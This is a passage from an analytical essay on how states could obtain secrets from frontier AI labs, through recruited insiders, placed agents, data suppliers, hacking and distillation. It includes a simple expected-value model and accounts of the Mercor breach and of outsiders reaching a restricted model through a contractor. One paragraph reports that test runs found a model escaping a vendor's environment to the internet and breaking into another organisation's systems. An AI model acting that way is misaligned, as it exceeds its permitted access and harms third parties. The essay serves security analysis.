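These measures work against people who lie about their identity or location. They would not have stopped Montes, who went to her office under her own name for sixteen years. They can also keep the lab from hiring honest engineers in other countries who can't come in.

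A remote hire who gets through can reach only what the employer makes available from outside. North Korea's workers mostly build websites, apps and general software, according to the alert. A lab that hired one for such work would have no reason to give him access to its training code. If the lab keeps its weights and main training code on machines that nobody can reach from home, he could stay for two years and never see them. His best chance of getting them might be to use his account to help hackers get into the network.

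A lab that applies all these rules to its own staff may still depend on suppliers that don't. A supplier may have hired its developers after a single video call, and the FBI (2025) warned that contract work is a common way for North Korean workers to get jobs.

### Who else can see inside a lab

A frontier lab gives access to many people it doesn't employ. What they see varies by lab, but the table shows the usual pattern.

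| Group | What they can normally see | What they normally can't |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | What the lab wants its next model to learn, with sample tasks and rules for grading them | Weights and training code |
| Evaluators | How new models behave, often before release, and sometimes internal data | Weights and most training methods |
| Cloud companies | The machines that store the lab's code and weights, usually in encrypted form | What the files mean, or which ones matter |
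| Software suppliers | Whatever passes through their programs, which can include passwords | Anything the lab keeps away from those programs |
| Recruiters | Which specialists the lab wants, for which teams and at what pay | Technical files |
| Building staff | Rooms, screens, whiteboards and who meets whom | The contents of the network |

Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, may need unusual access, as METR had at Anthropic. Another firm, Irregular, runs environments in which Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model reached the internet from Irregular's environment, or while using it, and broke into another organisation's systems. Nobody stole anything from Anthropic in these incidents, but they show that a lab's security depends partly on computers it doesn't run.

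Recruiters and building staff can be useful to a spy without seeing a file. If a lab suddenly asks a recruiter for ten specialists in one technique, the recruiter can guess what it plans to build. A cleaner can enter meeting rooms like the one where OpenAI staff found the hidden recorder.

Data suppliers probably learn the most about a lab's plans. Early language models learned mostly from internet text, but labs now also order *reinforcement-learning environments*, simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks while software scores its attempts. Dagher (2026) explains in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that a lab runs experiments, finds out what its model still can't do and goes back to the supplier for more. Anybody who handles these orders over a year can follow what the lab is working on and where it is stuck.

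How much a person at a supplier sees depends on the job. The data company Mercor brought in 256 bankers, lawyers, consultants and other professionals to build one set of tests, and each spent five to ten days on it. Someone with the right experience could probably start on such a project within weeks. She would see her own tasks and perhaps a few colleagues', and she might not know which lab would use them. A manager handling several customers would see far more, but a state would have to wait for its agent to reach that post or recruit someone who already held it.

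### The Mercor breach

In early April 2026 Mercor confirmed that hackers had broken into its systems. The company recruits experts to produce training data, and its customers then included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

The breach began with another supplier. A criminal group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials. It was found and removed within hours, but developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

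Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. A gang seeking a ransom has reason to exaggerate, and Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the claim.

Mercor's customers worried most that the breach had exposed their methods. The Next Web reported two days later that it may have revealed how they select and label data, as well as their training strategies. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions over the exposure of workers' personal information, including biometric data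 and screenshots of their computers. A list of the experts who work on the labs' data would also help an intelligence service choose whom to approach.

The known attackers were criminals, and no public report has connected a state to the breach. A state could still have obtained the data from the gang or from samples the gang published. But it would have had only one set of data, and the customers' plans in it would have gone out of date as they placed new orders.

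### Outsiders using Claude Mythos

Later that month, a small group of people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. Because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws, Anthropic had limited it to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences first. Bloomberg reported that the group, who were in a private chat together, were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

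One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had their own access. The group combined this access with information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, and used it to guess where the model was. So a leak from one supplier helped outsiders misuse another supplier's access.

The group was still using the model when the story came out about two weeks later, but reportedly hadn't used it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*.

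No report names a state here either. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. He inferred this from how easy getting in looked, and added that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access.

| | Mercor | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| When | Confirmed early April 2026 | From the day of its announcement in April 2026 |
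| Way in | Malicious code in a supplier's software | A contractor's access |
| What outsiders got | Company data, possibly including customers' training methods | Use of a restricted model |
| How long | A single theft, as far as the public knows | At least two weeks |
| State involvement | None reported | None reported |

The members of the group had access to a frontier model on its first day, without needing years of preparation. But they could only use it. Nothing suggests that they copied the weights, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the account or moving the model. In two weeks, a state might make a lot of progress searching its rivals' software for flaws, but it would learn much less about how to build a similar model.

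### Suppliers that serve several labs

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still among Mercor's customers in July. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market for this kind of data. A person in the right job at one of these companies could compare what several frontier labs ask for. If three labs all ordered long accounting tasks for the first time in the same month, she could be fairly sure that they were training models for accountants. A junior employee at one of those labs might know only her own team's part of the work.

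The labs know about this risk. In 2025 Google planned to stop using Scale AI, another data supplier, after Meta invested in it, because rival labs feared their plans would leak. Buteau cites a Reuters report of this in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* and concludes that suppliers now have to sell neutrality along with data.

Some suppliers also have Chinese customers. Dagher writes that China's six leading labs spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, that figure comes from a Forbes article of August 2026, which relied on two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labelling in general, and nobody has published a separate one for environments.

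In November 2026, ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, named nine suppliers in connection with work for Chinese labs, and said the evidence varied by supplier. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but says they bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue. He denies the accusation that Mercor helps them copy models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more clients there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

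These sales are legal, and selling a Chinese lab an environment is different from giving it another customer's secrets. But the two can overlap, because suppliers may adapt or reuse what they have built. Without using a spy, a Chinese lab could get a slightly altered version of an environment that an American lab ordered to fix a weakness.

Bought data can improve a model quickly. Mercor reported in September 2026 that training Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks written by specialists raised its first-attempt success rate on 480 separate test tasks from 16 to 27 percent. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from another supplier, Surge AI, "played a huge part" in improving earlier models from Moonshot and Z.ai. If so, lawful purchases have already helped shorten the lead a thief could get from stolen weights, since those two companies make some of the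 best open-weight models.

A lab can pay for exclusive use of an environment, which Dagher says costs four or five times as much. A good copy of an office chat program sells for about $300,000, so exclusive use would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million if that is the nonexclusive price. But the contract covers only the product, and the people who built it will remember what the lab asked for. Dagher wants the US government to ban sales of environments to listed Chinese developers, which would stop the lawful trade but not an agent inside the supplier.

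An agent at a supplier avoids one risk of a directed career, because her handlers don't have to guess years ahead which lab will lead. If she handles orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, she will see the leader's orders whichever of them is ahead, as long as all three remain customers. But a lab can leave, as Meta left Mercor after the breach. A lab that suspects a supplier can order from another, though it has few alternatives because four companies dominate the market.

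She would also see only what the lab ordered. From a request for 2,000 tasks in tax law, she could tell that the lab's model was weak at tax law and the lab meant to fix it. She wouldn't see how the lab trained on the tasks or what else it had tried, and she would learn whether the tasks worked only if the lab asked for more the next month.

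## When a slow placement would be worth starting

A recruited employee or a supplier's contractor can give a state secrets within months, but a student whom a state starts steering towards a lab in December 2026 might provide none until the end of 2032. By then the lab's present models and most of its present methods will be long out of date, so they can't be the state's reason for placing the student.

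A slow placement could still be worth starting if the aim is to watch a lab for years. An agent who arrives in 2032 reports on the lab's work that year and in later years, so her information is new when she gets it, however quickly it ages afterwards. A slow placement wouldn't work for stealing today's model, because a lab's secrets have short shelf lives.

The second plan fails if the lab's secrets stop mattering to the state before the agent can report them. That could happen because the state has caught up, or because the lab has moved so far ahead that its secrets no longer help. So the state has to estimate when that will happen, and whether an agent could report the secrets well before then.

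### Counting the useful years

A simple model puts the argument into numbers:

expected value = *p* × *v* × max(0, min(*L*, *D* − *T*))

Here *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds and *v* is the value of one year of access. *L* is the agent's tenure, *D* the state's horizon and *T* the time-to-access, all in years. Once the agent has access, she is useful until she loses it or until the horizon, *D* − *T* years later, whichever comes first. If the horizon comes before she gets access, the attempt is worth nothing.

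The following inputs are invented. A placement takes six years and then gives eight years of access. Recruiting an employee takes one year and then gives two years of access. Each route has a one-in-ten chance of success, and one year of access is worth 1.

| Horizon | One placement | One recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 0.2 |
| 7 years | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 years | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 15 years | 0.8 | 0.2 |

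With a horizon of seven years, the placed agent has one useful year, half as many as the recruit has. With a horizon of eight years, the two are equal. Each further year adds 0.1 to the placement until year 14, when the agent's tenure ends.

The break-even horizon is the placement's time-to-access plus the recruit's tenure times the ratio of the two chances of success. It varies considerably with these inputs.

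| Change to the inputs | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 8 years |
| The placement takes ten years | 12 years |
| The placement is half as likely to succeed as the recruitment | 10 years |
| The placement is a quarter as likely to succeed | Equal from 14 years on, never better |
| The recruit lasts four years | 10 years |
| No agent lasts more than two years | Equal from 8 years on, never better |

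The ten-year placement is closest to the older spy cases, which took seven to eleven years. Using the midpoints of RAND's 2024 scores for an ordinary state operation (50 percent for placement, 70 percent for bribes and cooperation), the break-even horizon is 8.8 years. But those scores cover a single step towards theft, and watching a lab for eight years takes much more.

The last row matters because a placed agent becomes valuable by staying a long time. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that AI makes new kinds of analysis possible for detecting human intelligence operations (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). If labs used such analysis to catch every agent within two years, a state would have no reason to place one who needed six years to reach secrets.

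Shelf life enters the model through *v*. If each of a lab's discoveries stays secret for four months, and the state needs two months to get it from the agent to its engineers and put it to use, each discovery gives the state two months of advantage. If the shelf life fell to three months, the advantage would be one month, so a year of access would be worth half as much. At two months, access would be worth nothing, however long the agent stayed. Koecher's service, which took eighteen months to receive its first material, would have got very little from an agent in an AI lab.

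### Costs, exposure and second attempts

A state also has to pay for the attempt and may suffer if the other side discovers it. RAND's 2024 study and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe placement as costly but highly effective once the agent is in use. Suppose, in the same invented units, that six years of support and handling cost 0.3 and a recruitment costs 0.05. Suppose also that exposure does damage worth 0.5, with a 30 percent chance of exposure for the placement and 20 percent for the recruitment. Adding the expected damage to the cost gives a total to subtract of 0.45 for the placement and 0.15 for the recruitment.

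With a 15-year horizon, the placement is now worth 0.35 and the recruitment 0.05. The break-even horizon rises from eight years to eleven. If the horizon is shorter than ten and a half years, the state would do better to leave the student alone.

Exposure can do damage well beyond one operation. If the police arrest an agent at a lab, other labs may tighten their checks, and the government may refuse visas to honest students from the same country. The state that sent the agent would then lose engineers who might have come home with useful skills. A state whose companies buy chips or training data from the target's country has more to lose than one already under heavy sanctions.

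Comparing one placement with one recruitment understates the value of recruitment, because the state can try again. If each attempt takes one year and gives two years of access when it works, the state can fit five attempts into 15 years. Before costs, those five attempts are worth 1.0 in total, compared with 0.8 for the placement.

But an employee who refuses may report the approach. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of forcing the state to give up on that lab, some of the later attempts never happen, and the five are worth only 0.67. Getting more staff to report approaches makes placement more attractive by comparison, so a lab that does this should also screen the people it hires more carefully.

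### Choosing a lab six years ahead

A state that began a six-year placement in 2020 could not have aimed it at Anthropic or xAI, which didn't exist yet, and it might have chosen a lab that has since fallen behind. If the chosen lab has only an even chance of still being worth watching, the placement's value halves and the break-even horizon rises to ten years.

The state can reduce this risk by waiting to choose an employer until the agent has finished her training. An agent can also change jobs. She would lose access for a few months, but AI researchers move between labs so often that nobody would find it odd.

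A state could instead get someone into a company before it becomes important. Winton and Jarvie's *China's spy network in the Golden State* cites William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that China values Silicon Valley partly for access to innovations "at their earliest stages". David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that a start-up can become strategically important within months and that the US government has no systematic way of noticing. An agent among a start-up's first 30 employees would probably have faced few checks, and she might be running a team by the time anyone thought of vetting her.

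Most start-ups never become important, though. If one in twenty does, a state would need to pay for about twenty agents to expect one to end up somewhere useful. It could move the other nineteen to better companies later, but they would have to get those jobs through ordinary applications.

### Fewer people and stricter checks

Labs are handing more research to AI systems, which could leave fewer people for a state to place or recruit. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, people still decide what needs doing, while several AI agents work on limited parts of it. The article adds that the amount of work OpenAI gives its agents doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

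Suppose automation cut the number of people who can see a lab's main training code from 150 to 30. A new employee would be much less likely to become one of them, but each of the 30 would direct more of the research and could tell a state more about it. If the chance of success fell to a fifth and the value of a year's access rose fivefold, the expected value of placing an agent would be the same.

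If a lab hired few researchers, a placement begun now would be especially likely to fail, because the agent would finish her training just as the jobs disappeared. A state could still try to recruit one of the 30, and an agent who had joined years earlier might be among them. The AI tools may also widen access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad permissions could show an employee information from a project she isn't cleared to see.

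Stricter vetting has a similar effect. At the highest of their five security levels, only people cleared by a single national government can see the most sensitive insights. Those people may have to live on or near the site, and they can change compartments only after a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Such a clearance normally requires citizenship. If getting citizenship added ten years to a foreign student's path, her time-to-access would be 16 years and the break-even horizon 18.

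An agent who was already a citizen and employed at the lab would avoid most of that wait. The new checks might catch her, but some American spies have passed such reviews. So a state that expects labs to adopt such rules in two years has a reason to place agents before then. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may need strong protection within several years to start building their screening now, because they can't set it up quickly.

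### People who are already abroad

A state doesn't have to begin with a new student. If it steered someone towards computer science five years ago and she needs only one more year to reach secrets, *T* is 1 for any decision it makes today, because the five years have passed whether or not it uses her.

With the same eight-year tenure and one-in-ten chance, she is worth 0.2 at a three-year horizon, the same as a recruit, and 0.6 at seven years, three times as much. An old placement can therefore be useful within a horizon that is far too short for a new one.

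A placed agent need not have been trained to spy on AI labs. A state could redirect an agent it had sent abroad to report on a university or a chip company. It could also ask for help from a citizen who had emigrated for her own reasons, although she would count as a recruit rather than a placed agent if she already worked at the lab. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) describes a man who moved to the United States in 2015 and settled in Oregon. By its account, an operative for China's Ministry of State Security recruited him in 2021, and he then found a source in the US Navy. The ministry didn't have to plan or pay for his first six years in the country.

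If a state had ten such people, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65 percent. But their chances aren't fully independent, since one arrest could lead investigators to the others.

Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many people any state has in this position. The number of its citizens studying or working abroad doesn't help estimate this, because nearly all of them went for reasons unrelated to espionage.

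### How far away is the horizon?

OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, set that date in October 2025, along with a September 2026 target for an automated research intern. OpenAI says it met the intern target on time, which makes the 2028 date a little more credible, though the company judged its own success and building the researcher is much harder.

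Suppose a state believes that whoever has automated researchers first will gain a permanent lead, and that secrets taken after March 2028 will be useless to it. In December 2026 its horizon is fifteen months, so a six-year placement is worth nothing. The recruit in the example, who takes a year to win over, would have three useful months and be worth 0.025. Such a state needs people who already have access.

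A government's own plans can give a longer horizon. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April that China hopes to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. If Beijing were sure of succeeding by the end of that year, its horizon would be about four years, still too short for a placement that starts with a new student. But Mahmood thinks that China lacks the money, talent and chips to match its ambitions. A Chinese planner who privately agreed would expect to need American secrets in 2032 and beyond, and so would have a reason to start a slow placement.

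Some forecasts are much slower. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A state that planned around that date would have about 20 years, long enough for the student to serve her full eight. But 2047 is probably too late for this purpose, because the survey predates reasoning models and doing every task is a higher bar than automating AI research.

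A state can weigh more than one possible horizon. Suppose it thinks the horizon will be either three years or 15. Before costs, a placement is as good as a recruitment if the longer horizon has a one-in-four chance, because a quarter of 0.8 is 0.2. With the costs above, that chance has to be about 63 percent. It has to be just under half if the state can avoid half the cost by dropping the placement after three years, once it sees that the short horizon was right.

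These calculations assume that the value of access stays level until the horizon and then drops to zero. Automated research could instead make access more valuable over time. A lab's secrets in 2029 might include a system that does the work of a thousand researchers, and a state that was behind would want that more than anything the lab has today. If a year of access were worth twice as much by the time the placed agent arrived, the original break-even horizon would fall from eight years to seven.

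Some states would want to know what a lab can do even if they had no hope of copying it. According to Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a September 2026 article that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a leap in hacking ability. Chen didn't say that anyone had used them against China. His article suggests a use for an agent at either company, though it is no evidence that his ministry has one. An agent could warn of a new model months before its release, and a state would still want such warnings after its own models had caught up.

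### What officials think states are doing

American officials and former officials say openly that foreign spies are after the labs. They say much less about which route those spies prefer.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) describes the July hearing as part of a yearlong review of whether American intelligence agencies are ready for the next 25 years. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told the committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterintelligence had fallen far behind. According to Defense One, he said the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to embed spies in American firms.

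McMaster's remark comes closest to describing placement, but "embed" could also cover people whom China recruited after they were hired. Seth Jones, another witness, wrote in his testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, that Chinese intelligence uses human sources extensively. But he was writing about hacking when he described how China tries to skip the slow stages of research and development.

Feith, in separate testimony to the same committee, named hacking, insiders and the copying of models through their public interfaces as the main threats to frontier labs. His example of an insider was Linwei Ding, but nobody has accused China of sending Ding to Google. Feith also wrote that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only as long as it took Soviet spies to penetrate the Manhattan Project. This overstates how fast and decisive the espionage was, since the Soviets had sources at Los Alamos in 1944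 but did not test a bomb until 1949.

The Korea Daily's November article, which summarises American press reports, reports that US authorities believe Beijing has mobilised agencies, companies and ordinary citizens to obtain AI and chip technology. It calls people China's most heavily used asset and cites a European estimate of 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. Many of them presumably work on security inside China, so the figure is a poor guide to how many could be sent after an AI lab. The article's examples include hacking, investment and research funding. In a British case that required no placement, MI5 said that a Chinese-linked institution had paid for academic work on AI and passed the findings to Chinese intelligence, and that more than 100 researchers might have helped without knowing it.

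More specific warnings mostly concern people who already have access. The South China Morning Post's *US and 'Five Eyes' allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese officers were using LinkedIn and similar sites to recruit people with access to classified information. *Transnational repression*, by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, adds that the officers pose as recruiters, build a relationship and may pay for reports. An officer can write to hundreds of people at almost no cost, and the first useful answer may come within weeks.

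*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) calls insiders the most damaging route in Chinese economic espionage. IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* reports that David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a blend of hacking, human intelligence, academic work and investment to another House committee in June. Neither account distinguishes between employees a state recruited and agents it placed.

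RAND's experts rated placement separately, but few specialised in spying. Of the 20 people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, three had expertise in human intelligence, though the workshop still named it the highest-priority threat. In the 2024 study, the experts agreed that insiders were a major risk but disagreed more about what capable states could do than about what weaker attackers could do. The high score for placement by a top state is therefore among the less certain.

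Most of these witnesses wanted more money or attention for counterintelligence, which is a fair reason for scepticism. The lack of a public case of a state steering a student into a frontier lab is only weak evidence against such placements. *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) cites former FBI officials who said companies and officials have sometimes played down suspected espionage there to protect businesses. It also describes a suspected Chinese operative whom the FBI found in the late 1980s at a firm doing classified research, a case that took more than 35 years to become public.

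Together, these accounts support the claim that states want what the labs have and use insiders to get it. They are not good evidence that any state prefers placing an agent and waiting six years to contacting an insider on LinkedIn.

### Hacking and copying a model from outside

A state can also get some of a lab's work without anyone inside. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale since late 2024 through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

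Feith writes that in April the White House spoke of tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies sent its Claude models more than 16 million queries. These are accusations against companies, and a government could benefit from the results without having ordered any of the activity.

Copying of this kind can start almost at once. Suppose it has a nine in ten chance of working, continues until the horizon and gives the state a tenth of what an agent inside would provide each year. It is then worth 0.27 over three years, compared with 0.2 for the recruit, and 0.63 over seven years, compared with 0.1 for the new placement. The placement provides more per year once the agent arrives, but by then the state has had six years of copied answers.

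The state can place an agent and also copy the lab's released models by training on their answers, so the agent's value depends on what she adds to the copying. Copying gives no access to unreleased models, and the answers don't include the training code or the failed experiments. The lab can also close accounts and limit what its models reveal. An agent's reports on unreleased work would therefore keep most of their value even if the copying went well.

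Hacking competes more directly with a placed agent, because it can reach internal files and last for years. RAND's 2024 study noted that most of the advanced hacking groups it considered went undiscovered for years. Earlier RAND research, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, found that software flaws known only to the people exploiting them stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. A state that found such a flaw in a lab's systems could reach secrets within months and keep its access for close to the placed agent's eight years. RAND's experts also disagreed less about ordinary hacking than about spying through people, so a cautious planner would have firmer estimates for hacking.

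That advantage may shrink. AI models have become good at finding flaws, and Feith wants defenders to use them to repair systems before attackers get the same ability. If labs find most of the flaws in their own networks within months, hackers will keep their access for less time, but an agent with a valid login doesn't depend on software flaws.

Human agents would matter most at a lab that had reached the highest security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine such a lab, with compartments that share no network, buildings or suppliers. A hacker who controlled every computer in one compartment would learn nothing about the others, so a state would have to recruit or place somebody in each. A single agent would see only one compartment after six years of preparation, and her handlers would have had to begin without knowing what the lab would keep there.
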